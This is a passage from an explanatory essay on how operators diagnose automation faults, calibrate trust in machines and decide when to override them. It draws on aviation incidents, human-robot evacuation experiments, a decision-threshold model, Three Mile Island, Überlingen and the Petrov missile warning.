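To guard against false readings, the flight control computers compared the angle of attack from all three units and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of these deviated from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single false spike, but if a second spike was present 1.2 seconds after the first began, the computers could accept the false value. Airbus had not foreseen this pattern, and in 28 million flight hours it had never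 before affected an aircraft's path.

At 12:42 it did, and the computers commanded the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The captain pulled back on the control stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before returning to its altitude. The dive threw passengers and crew against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

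The crew then worked through the messages on the central display. They switched the captain's attitude and heading display to take its data from unit 3, and turned one of the three flight control computers off and on again. Neither step stopped unit 1 from sending air data to the flight control computers. At 12:45 the aircraft dived again, less steeply, and lost 400 feet.

By now the crew could not silence the warnings, and the messages were scrolling too fast to use. The crew noticed that the automatic trim had stopped working and took this to mean that the flight controls had dropped to their most basic setting, called direct law. The controls were actually in an intermediate setting, and the trim had failed for a different reason. The mistake did no harm, because the captain had to trim the aircraft by hand either way.

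The crew decided to land at Learmonth, a nearby airfield on the Western Australian coast, because they thought the aircraft might dive again and people needed medical help. The captain switched off the automatic throttle in case the bad data reached the engine controls. The crew told everyone to stay seated with seat belts fastened, and kept the cabin crew in their seats even though some passengers needed treatment.

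They also kept looking for the cause. At 12:56 the first officer phoned the airline's maintenance centre in Sydney, which was receiving the fault messages automatically. The engineers noticed that the messages had unit 1 in common, but other information pointed to the control surfaces on the tail, and at first they suggested no action. Later they suggested switching off one of the flight control computers if the crew saw fit. The crew discussed this and switched it off at 13:20, but the messages and warnings continued.

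After that they concentrated on landing. The captain descended in wide turns in case of another dive, and the crew checked the flight controls while still above 10,000 feet. They landed at 13:32, fifty minutes after the first dive, without knowing what had caused it.

The pilots could have prevented the first dive only by switching off the air data part of unit 1, using a switch on the panel above their heads. The ATSB concluded that it was not reasonable to expect this crew, or most others, to do so in the two minutes available, because no message or procedure called for it.

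Two other flights support that judgement. In 2006 the same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft, without causing a dive. That crew switched off the air data part after 30 minutes, when they saw a fault light flickering. In December 2008 a similar unit failed on another Qantas A330. By then engineers on the ground had diagnosed the fault and Airbus had issued a procedure, so the crew could switch off the air data part after 28 seconds without having to diagnose the fault themselves.

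Even the engineers never found the full explanation. Investigators judged most possible triggers unlikely, including a software bug and radio interference. They could not confirm or rule out that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

The ATSB did not blame the central display for overloading the crew, because the display's rules for ordering messages suited almost every other emergency. The main difficulty was that the one message that would have solved the problem did not appear in time.

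### Air France 447 and the JetBlue A320

Less than eight months later, on 1 June 2009, the crew of another A330 faced unreliable airspeed readings. Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night, near storms, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected. An Inside Science article on the reframing model gives this disconnection as an example of an event that can both startle and surprise. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, then fell for more than three minutes and hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

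Both crews heard stall warnings, but only those on the Air France flight were real. The Air France crew never identified the stall. The warning sounded for almost a minute and then stopped, because the measured speed was so low that the system rejected the data. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading recovered and the warning started again. A pilot who had misunderstood the situation could take this as proof that lowering the nose was a mistake.

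The Qantas captain could compare a jumping display with two steady ones. On the Air France flight, ice affected several probes at about the same time, so comparing airspeeds helped much less. The crew did have other evidence. The aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose high and its engines at high power, which a stall would explain. But the crew had to work that out in the dark, within a minute or two, while the Qantas crew had clear weather and an aircraft that mostly flew normally. The two flights are therefore a poor guide to which crew was more skilled.

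A more recent case shows how little time there can be for diagnosis. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the American investigators' account, reproduced in the independent database NTSB Reports (2025). The dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency, BEA. The agency thinks the dive probably happened while control was switching between two of the computers that move the control surfaces.

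The automation on this flight caused the dive and then recovered from it. A pilot who needed several seconds to work out what was happening would have understood it only after the dive was over. The crew still had to decide whether to continue to Newark in an aircraft that had dived once, and they diverted to Tampa.

Four weeks later, European and American regulators issued emergency directives, after Airbus identified the computers' software design as a possible contributing factor. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that the problem potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft and that solar radiation may have triggered it. The investigators' account does not mention radiation and describes the investigation as still open.

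### Diagnosing without a full explanation

An operator who cannot find the cause can still work in a sensible order by stabilising the system, comparing independent sources, saying what the problem seems to be, and then looking for a test that could prove that diagnosis wrong.

Stabilising comes first because it gives people time to do everything else. The Qantas captain flew the aircraft by the instruments that still agreed before anyone tried to explain the messages. Landman and colleagues found that the order matters when they taught pilots a checklist called COOL, for "calm down, observe, outline, lead". The pilots liked it and made better decisions in some situations, but it added to their workload, and they sometimes went through it when something else needed attention first. The researchers' newer version, "aviate, breathe, check", puts flying the aircraft first. In a plant, stabilising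 might mean cutting the feed to a reactor. The operator should choose an action that is safe under every likely explanation, because nobody yet knows which one is true.

The next step is to compare sources that do not share a cause of failure. In icy cloud, several airspeed probes may count as only one source, because ice can block them all. A different kind of measurement is often better than another of the same kind. Falling altitude can reveal a stall when every airspeed reading is wrong, and a flow meter can reveal a cooling problem while the temperature still looks normal. The machine's explanation of its own behaviour is not an independent source either, because it may rest on the same bad data.

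The operator should then state the suspected cause and the evidence for it aloud. Saying "I think unit 1 is bad, because only my screen is jumping" gives a colleague something to disagree with. It also helps the operator notice when they move from one idea to another. The best reason to do this is that stress narrows attention, and a colleague who hasn't made the same wrong assumption may see what the operator has missed. The COOL experiment tested all four items together, so it does not show how much speaking aloud adds.

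A good test gives different results depending on which explanation is true. Suppose the plant operator thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the thermometer is faulty and a 30 per cent chance that the reactor is overheating. The operator could check whether the thermometer has an old maintenance note. If 90 per cent of faulty thermometers and 80 per cent of sound ones have such a note, finding one raises the chance of a fault only from 70 to 72 per cent.

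The operator would learn far more from reading a second, independent thermometer than from any amount of searching for old maintenance notes. Suppose the second thermometer shows a normal temperature 95 per cent of the time when the first one is faulty, and only 5 per cent of the time when the reactor is overheating. A normal reading then raises the chance that the first one is faulty to about 98 per cent, and a high reading lowers it to about 11 per cent.

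The operator should also say beforehand which result would count against a suspected cause. When the Qantas crew switched off a flight control computer and the warnings continued, they had good evidence that this computer was not producing them. If the crew had instead waited to see whether the aircraft dived again, ten minutes without a dive would have shown very little, because it had dived only twice.

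Some tests are too dangerous to try. Switching off a computer removes a backup and may remove a protection the operator needs. Software that pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor contributed to two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, but that doesn't justify switching off protections at random. It is better to choose a test the operator can reverse, and to do it while there is still room to recover. The Qantas crew did this when they checked the flight controls at more than 10,000 feet, where they would have had some height to spare if the aircraft had responded badly.

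Operators should stop searching for a cause once the answer would no longer change what they do. The Qantas crew would have headed for Learmonth whether the fault was in unit 1 or in a flight control computer, because either might have caused another dive. They did not know when one might come, so throughout the descent the captain flew by hand and everyone else stayed strapped in.

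## How trust changes when a machine misbehaves

The Qantas crew did not find out during the flight why their aircraft had dived, but they still had to decide which parts of it to keep using. Operators without a full explanation base such decisions partly on how much they trust each part of the machine, and a failure gives them reason to reconsider that trust.

### Matching trust to what the machine can do

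In Lee and See's model, people form beliefs about a machine from what they see and hear about it. These beliefs shape their trust, which in turn shapes what they intend to do. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because circumstances can prevent people from acting on their intentions.

Overtrust can lead to misuse, which is relying on a machine for something it cannot do. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

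Suppose a lane-keeping system keeps the car in its lane on 99 of 100 trips in sunshine and 80 of 100 in snow, while the driver expects 99 and 95. The driver overtrusts the system in snow. The driver's trust also has what Lee and See call low resolution, because a large drop in the system's capability produces only a small drop in trust.

Trust can be specific in two ways. It has high temporal specificity if it changes as the machine's abilities change from moment to moment. It has high functional specificity if the person judges the machine's parts and modes separately. For example, a driver in snow might distrust the automatic steering but still trust the speed control.

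How much trust survives a failure depends on what it was based on. Lee and See list three bases: the machine's past performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers intended. Trust with only one basis is fragile. An operator who trusts a controller only because it has worked for a year has no reason left to trust it when it fails. If the operator also knows how the controller works, they may be able to trace the failure to a broken thermometer and keep trusting the rest of the system.

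### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

An operator who distrusts an automatic controller still needs a better alternative, which is often to do the job by hand. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice with people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. The operators generally used automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and switched to manual when their self-confidence was higher than their trust.

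A simplified version of the model gives the chance that an operator chooses manual control:

P(manual) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b + k(T − S)))

Here T is trust in the automation and S is self-confidence, both rated on the same scale. The positive number k sets how strongly the operator responds to the gap between T and S, and b is the operator's standing preference for automatic control. Lee and Moray's full model also included the operator's previous choice, because people tend to stay with the control mode they are already using.

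Suppose a fault lowers two operators' trust from 7 to 4 on a ten-point scale, with k = 1 and b = 0. The first operator rates their own manual skill at 5, so the chance of choosing manual control rises from 12 to 73 per cent. The second operator, a novice, rates theirs at 2, so the same loss of trust raises the chance only from about 1 to 12 per cent.

The model predicts what operators do, which may not be what they should do. The novice may be right to leave a faulty controller on if manual control would go worse. Operators can also be more confident than their skills justify. If manual skills fade as Bainbridge described, a veteran may still feel confident, switch to manual and make the swings in the process larger. The right choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

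### Forty drivers and a car that swerves

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tracked drivers' trust through a system failure and afterwards. They recruited 40 drivers aged 19 to 52 who had little or no experience of automated driving. In a simulator, the car steered and kept its speed on a motorway, and the drivers were free to watch YouTube on a tablet. The drivers remained responsible for safety and could take control at any time, but the researchers did not tell them about the system's limits.

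Each driver made three drives of about 15 minutes along the same 33 km of road. In the low-risk drive, the weather was sunny and the car drove reliably. In the high-risk drive, it rained heavily, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half their payment depended on their performance. In the last drive, the car twice swerved right into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. This happened early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the other half.

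The researchers asked the drivers eight times per drive to rate their trust in the system at that moment from 1 to 7. They also counted how often drivers took over and used eye-tracking glasses to record where the drivers looked. Average trust was 5.72 in the low-risk drive and 3.77 in the high-risk drive. The average number of takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and the share of time spent looking at the video fell from 42 to 27 per cent.

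In the last drive, trust fell immediately after the first swerve, by an average of 31 per cent when the swerve came early and 35 per cent when it came late, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected an early failure to reduce trust more, because drivers would have had less time to learn how the system worked.

Among the 20 drivers who experienced the early failure, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it fully recovered over the next two ratings. Drivers also watched the road more after the failure, then went back to the video. By the end, the time they spent watching the road did not differ significantly from the start.

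One weakness is that everyone did the low-risk drive first. The researchers argue, fairly it seems, that trust usually grows with practice, so the order should have worked against their result. A bigger problem is that the high-risk drive combined bad weather, money and worse steering, so nobody can tell how much drivers were responding to the danger and how much to the car's visibly worse driving.

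### Does the recovery show good calibration?

Drivers' trust fell when the car drove badly and recovered when it drove well, which shows high temporal specificity. Their trust may still have been poorly calibrated, because calibration compares trust with what the car can do, and a car can drive well for a while with a fault still in it. The drivers did not know why the car had swerved or whether it would swerve again.

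After the second early swerve, about 11 minutes of the drive remained. Suppose a car with this fault swerves at random, on average twice in 15 minutes. It would go 11 minutes without swerving about 23 per cent of the time. If a driver initially thought the fault was equally likely to have gone or remained, then after 11 minutes without a swerve they should still put the chance that it remained at about 19 per cent.

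Some lasting caution would therefore have been reasonable. We cannot tell from the ratings whether the drivers kept any, because no score from 1 to 7 corresponds to a 19 per cent chance of a fault. Ebinger and colleagues suggest helping drivers to adjust their trust after a failure, so that they do not lose the benefits of automation for longer than necessary. This would be good advice if someone had fixed the fault, but dangerous if the fault had only stopped appearing.

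Trust can also change when the machine's reliability does not. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had people review a system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. All groups thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy stayed the same. When the task was to pick out the words that showed a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion, people thought the system was improving, although its accuracy again stayed the same. An operator who spends a shift correcting a machine's mistakes may come to think it worse than it is.

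### The robot in the smoke

The drivers in the simulator became more careful after a failure, but volunteers in a mock fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology did not. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led them, one at a time, to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

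While each volunteer was reading an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door to find the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had come in through.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues report that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it guide them badly a few minutes before. Thirteen people is a small group, but the result is unlikely to be due to luck. If one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would contain no refusers only about 5 per cent of the time.

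The researchers then tried worse failures on other volunteers. In one variant, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In another, it pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018), a later paper from the group, reports that 40 followed or waited, one more than in Robinette's count. They included 27 of the 29 who had seen the robot fail and all 13 who had not.

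### Trust, authority or no other idea

The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites the experiment, along with drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers, as evidence that people trust machines even when warned. The volunteers' behaviour fits the definition of automation bias, but the experiment doesn't show whether they followed the robot because they trusted it.

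Eighty-one per cent of the volunteers agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it, but *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* suggests that they may have inferred this afterwards from what they had done. Most had noticed the robot's earlier mistake but followed it anyway.

The researchers suggested in 2016 that the robot might have become an authority figure under time pressure. Its label and lights make this plausible, but the researchers did not compare it with a robot that looked less official.

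The volunteers may also have seen no alternative. Many said they had not noticed the exit sign and had concentrated almost entirely on the robot. The group defines trust as requiring a choice between relying and not relying, so by that definition someone who never considered another route was not trusting the robot. Others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in danger, or assumed it was part of the experiment, so they saw little risk in following the robot.

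Computer simulations give some support to the idea that having an alternative affects whether people follow a robot. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), people moved through a virtual office with a clearly displayed exit sign. When the robot had earlier taken them on a detour, 24 per cent followed it, compared with 71 per cent when it had not. Across the whole experiment, 85 per cent of those who did not follow the robot went to the nearby marked exit.

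*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar simulation in which an animated crowd ran the other way. After the robot made a mistake, about 12 per cent of people followed it and 78 per cent followed the crowd. People seem willing to abandon an unreliable robot when another way out is obvious. But participants at home computers are in no danger and can look around calmly, so the simulations do not isolate the effect of the exit sign or the crowd. A better test would repeat the smoke experiment with a conspicuous exit sign.

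*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, comes close to a replication. The researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning the 112 participants, and about 95 per cent followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. This confirms that people will follow a robot in a realistic evacuation. However, the 2016 result was surprising because people followed the robot even after it had made mistakes, and the summary of the 2023 study does not mention any earlier mistakes.

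There is little evidence from other laboratories. In a 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner found only one test of a physical evacuation robot outside his own group's work. About 12 per cent of evacuees followed the robot in that test. The 100 per cent figure therefore describes one robot in one corridor and is not a good guide to the rate elsewhere.

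### When one fault casts doubt on other devices

An operator who sees one device make an error may start to doubt the devices around it. In Lee and See's terms, this trust has low functional specificity, meaning that the operator judges the system as a whole rather than each part. If one of a plant's twenty gas detectors gives a string of false alarms, the operator may become slower to respond to the other nineteen.

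When one device goes wrong, operators should also doubt any other device that shares something that could have caused the fault. Suppose a detector gives a wrong reading, and there is a 70 per cent chance that its own sensor has failed and a 30 per cent chance that the fault is in a power supply it shares with a second detector. If a bad supply would make both detectors wrong, the chance that the second is wrong too is at least 30 per cent. If the two have separate supplies and nothing else in common, the first fault is very little evidence about the second detector. For the same reason, the Qantas captain was sensible to switch off the automatic throttle, which might have been using data from the faulty unit.

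Operators can draw this distinction only if they know what the devices share. Lee and See note that trust with high functional specificity may require information about each part of the system. A diagram of shared sensors and power supplies would help, as would a fault message that names the affected devices. People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that devices are independent because they have separate screens.

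Researchers also have to keep trust from carrying over between trials. Ebinger and colleagues told their drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, so that a swerve in one drive would not lower their trust in the next.

### Repairing trust

A machine's designers can try to win back trust with an apology, a promise, a reason to rely on the machine now, or a run of good performance. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* tested the first three with 319 people. A virtual robot led people to a meeting room by a detour. A speech bubble above the robot displayed an apology for the delay or a promise to be a better guide. Some people saw the message straight after the detour, and others saw it during a later emergency.

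Messages shown right after the mistake had no significant effect. During the emergency, both the apology and the promise raised the share of people who followed the robot to about the level seen with a robot that had made no mistake. An empty speech bubble did not, so drawing attention does not by itself explain the effect. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "this time" is more convincing than one about a next time that may never come. The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies, because the early and late apologies did not differ significantly.

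Another reason to doubt the size of these effects is that the researchers excluded people who could not correctly identify the message afterwards. People who had seen no message did not take this test, so only the message groups were screened for attention. This matters less for the comparison between early and late promises, because both groups took the test.

Most worryingly, the message "This exit is closer" persuaded significantly more people to follow the robot, although the exit was about as far away as the marked one. Participants did not try to check. Nayyar and colleagues found a similar effect with the crowd. When the robot's message claimed that it knew the closest exit, the share who followed rose from 12 to 44 per cent, although the two exits were again equally far away. The 12 per cent came from an earlier study, *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019),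 so participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

Such messages change people's behavior but not the machine's abilities, so a well-timed message from a faulty machine could lead people to trust it more than they should. Messages also take time to read. In a second experiment by Nayyar and colleagues, a long explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

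A record of reliable performance is a sounder basis for trust, but it takes a long time to build. To be 95 per cent confident that a machine fails in fewer than one in 100 attempts, an operator would need to see 299 attempts in a row without a failure. An operator could see that many attempts by a machine that sorts parcels, but not by one that handles a rare emergency, and no operator can collect such evidence during the emergency.

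A quicker remedy is to find the faulty part, isolate it and let the operator verify that the rest works. The operator then has a reason to trust the remaining parts that does not depend on the machine's own reports. Robinette and colleagues also concluded from the smoke experiment that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning (The Christian Science Monitor, *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, 2016). The second option is more realistic, though it works only for faults that the machine can detect.

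### Asking people and watching what they do

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching what people do, and the two measures can conflict. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* describes two versions of a virtual maze in which people could use a robot guide. In one version, they earned up to a dollar extra for getting out quickly. After the robot guided them badly, many said they trusted it less but used it again, because they thought a bad guide was better than none. In the other version, they had to get out in time for their character to survive an emergency, and their stated trust closely matched their behaviour.

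The mismatch was greater in an experiment, reviewed in the same paper, in which a robot asked passers-by to let it into a locked student dormitory. Fifteen people identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them opened the door anyway.

Lee and See's chain from trust to behaviour explains much of this. Whether operators act on their trust also depends on the available alternatives, their workload and their confidence in their own skill. A tired controller may distrust an automatic system but leave it on because they have no attention to spare for manual control. Someone who records only that the system stayed on would wrongly conclude that the controller trusted it.

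People answering a questionnaire may infer their trust from what they have just done, as the volunteers in the smoke may have. If they answer at the end of a session, they can also give too much weight to the last thing that happened. Ebinger and colleagues think this may be why earlier studies disagreed about whether early or late failures do more harm to trust. They asked a single question repeatedly, which avoids that problem but is less precise than a full questionnaire and does not show why trust changed.

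A person's general tendency to trust machines also poorly predicts how vigilant they will be. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53 per cent of an automatic system's failures, compared with 19 per cent for those who scored low. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, but Lee and See say this needs more research.

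Questions about imagined situations may reveal even less. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), 66 seafarers and nautical students looked at pictures of ships on collision courses, with advice from a simulated AI assistant. Their trust scores were nearly the same for a simple encounter and a crowded, ambiguous one. The questionnaire may have missed a real difference in trust, or the respondents may have had no reason to trust the assistant less in the second case, since its advice was correct in both.

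Behaviour is therefore the better measure of whether an operator will step in, as long as the operator knows of a workable alternative and has something to lose. The measure should cover where people look as well as which switches they press. Ebinger's drivers could leave the automation on and watch the road more closely, a change that would not have shown up in a count of takeovers alone.

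## Deciding whether to override

An override is a decision to stop, reverse or disregard what a machine is doing or advising. The operator can go wrong by leaving a faulty machine in charge or by overruling one that was right. Without better information, an operator can make one of these mistakes less often only by making the other more often. At the resin plant, someone who stops the feed at every odd reading is unlikely to have a runaway reaction but will spoil a lot of good resin.

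### How sure the operator needs to be

Whether to override depends on the probability p that the machine is wrong, the loss L from leaving a wrong machine in charge, the loss K from overriding a correct one, and the probability s that the operator's own action succeeds.

If the operator leaves the machine alone, the expected loss is pL. An operator who overrides can lose in two ways. The machine may have been right, which adds (1 − p)K to the expected loss, or it may have been wrong and the manual action may fail, which adds p(1 − s)L. Overriding is therefore better when

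(1 − p)K + p(1 − s)L < pL.

Subtracting p(1 − s)L from both sides leaves (1 − p)K < psL, and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > K ÷ (K + sL).

Suppose that stopping the feed needlessly spoils one batch, so K = 1, and that leaving a faulty controller running does damage worth nine batches, so L = 9. If manual action always works, the threshold is 1/10, or 10 per cent. If it works half the time, the threshold is 1/5.5, or about 18 per cent.

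An operator who thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the controller is wrong falls between the two. Leaving the controller alone has an expected loss of 1.35 batches. Overriding it has an expected loss of 0.85 if the operator is sure to succeed, but about 1.53 if the chance of success is 50 per cent. So a skilled operator should override even though the controller is probably working, while an unskilled operator with the same evidence should not.

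Chowdhury and Tanvir's rule for investigating security alerts is the same formula with s = 1. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected values similarly at the design stage, to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and how likely a failure is to begin with.

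The threshold assumes that a failed override does no more harm than leaving the machine alone. If it could do more harm, the operator needs to be surer that the machine is wrong. The calculation must also use the operator's actual chance of success, which may be lower than they think. Nobody will do this calculation during an emergency, but engineers can estimate K and L beforehand and turn the result into an instruction, such as "stop the feed if you think there is at least a one in ten chance that the controller is wrong".

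### Delay, irreversible actions and partial measures

Waiting often brings better information, but the fault may get harder to fix in the meantime. Suppose the operator puts the chance of a fault at 15 per cent and is sure to succeed by acting now, for an expected loss of 0.85. A reading due in thirty seconds will show whether the controller is wrong. If the delay cuts the chance of success to 50 per cent, waiting has an expected loss of about 0.68 and is the better choice. If the delay cuts it to 30 per cent, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 0.95 and the operator should act at once.

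Waiting breaks even if the chance of success after the delay is 37 per cent. If the operator instead thinks a fault is as likely as not, that chance must be 89 per cent, so almost any delay is too long. Real readings are seldom conclusive, which makes waiting even less worthwhile.

A mistaken override does less harm if the operator can undo it. If restarting the feed within a minute saves most of the batch, K might fall from 1 to 0.1, and the threshold drops to about 1 per cent. If stopping the feed would instead ruin the reactor, K might be 9, and the operator should be more than 50 per cent sure before stopping it. If the machine's own next step is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, a short pause is usually justified even on weak evidence.

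Operators often have intermediate options besides doing nothing or stopping the process completely. Suppose that halving the feed loses 0.2 of a batch if the controller is right and prevents 60 per cent of the damage if it is wrong. The table shows the expected losses, in batches, for an operator whose actions always work.

| Chance that the controller is wrong | Leave it alone | Halve the feed | Stop the feed |
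|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 2.70 | 1.22 | 0.70 |

Halving the feed is the best choice when the chance of a fault is between about 4 and 18 per cent. Many real emergencies fall in that range, where the operator suspects a fault but has no proof.

Operators can take partial measures only if the system allows them. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should provide several kinds of intervention besides an emergency stop, and illustrates them with a car that parks itself. The driver can pause the car while small children walk past, steer by hand for a while to protect the ground around a tree, or tell the car to turn further from the tree this time.

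In Herrmann's scheme, such interventions end automatically after a set time or event, so nobody has to remember to switch the automation back on. This works better in a car park than in an emergency, where control might return to a machine that is still faulty. An operator who has overridden a suspect controller should have to approve its return to control.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

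Two minutes into the incident, the pressure dropped sharply and two large emergency pumps started automatically. They poured in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute, according to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. The operators were watching the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the pressure high enough to stop the hot water in the reactor from boiling. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979), they had learned in training to judge from the level in this tank whether the reactor had enough water. The level was rising, so they concluded that there was plenty.

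They also worried that the system would fill completely, leaving no steam to cushion changes in pressure. They cut the flow from the pumps to less than 100 gallons a minute.

But the open valve was at the top of the pressurizer, so the water level there could rise while the reactor was losing water. The falling pressure was a sign of this loss, but the operators relied on the level and the light. The leak lasted more than two hours. Much of the core was above the water for long periods and suffered severe damage. Investigators concluded that if the operators had not cut back the pumps, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

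Here K was far larger than L, because wrongly overriding the pumps could destroy the reactor, while wrongly leaving them on would have overfilled the system. If K was, say, a hundred times L, the operators needed to be about 99 per cent sure that the pumps were wrong. A level reading that conflicted with the pressure could not justify that much confidence. The operators could have turned the pumps back up while water still covered the core, but they had no planned check that would have prompted them to.

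It would be unfair to blame only the operators. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the training simulator could not reproduce what the operators were seeing. The written procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that water would keep escaping until someone closed a backup valve.

There had also been a warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps because the pressurizer level was rising. The mistake did no serious harm, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of its power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. More than a year before the accident, engineers at the reactor's manufacturer and at another power company saw the danger, as did an official at the regulator, but none of these organisations passed clear instructions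 to the plants. A rule to leave the pumps running while the pressure was falling would have spared the operators at Three Mile Island a judgement they were badly placed to make.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the last minutes second by second.

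One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while a colleague rested. The controller was working at two screens and trying to phone an airport about a third aircraft on a faulty line. Maintenance work had also disabled the visual collision alert on the radar screen, and the controller did not know this. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

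Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. When two aircraft with TCAS are in conflict, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic. Seven seconds later, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Just as its crew began to do so, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing's pilots to descend.

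A copilot with no official duties on the Tupolev that night pointed out the system's instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction because the crew had not acknowledged it, and the BFU thinks the pilots took this as confirmation. The repetition was hardly new evidence, since it came from the same person looking at the same radar.

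The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller did not take in the message. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS issued a command for the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot again pointed this out. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

When the pilots on the Tupolev disregarded TCAS, they were flying towards an aircraft whose crew was obeying it, which made K enormous. They may have thought they were only giving up one source of help. The controller could not have told them otherwise, because TCAS did not send its orders to the ground.

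Either source of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it, so a shared rule about which to follow mattered more here than good judgement in either cockpit. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it when their paths crossed. If the Tupolev had climbed, the two aircraft would have moved apart.

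The crews had no such rule. The Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and TCAS orders as recommendations, but also prohibited manoeuvres against those orders. The BFU named incomplete and contradictory regulations among the causes and recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says. The rule now in force in Europe and Britain, in UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to do so unless it would endanger the aircraft. FlightGlobal explains that one reason to prefer TCAS is that its information is faster and more accurate than the controller's radar, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

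### Petrov and the missile warning

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the warning was probably false, and he was right. He later said he doubted it mainly because the satellites had reported only five missiles, when a real first strike would probably have involved hundreds, and because ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

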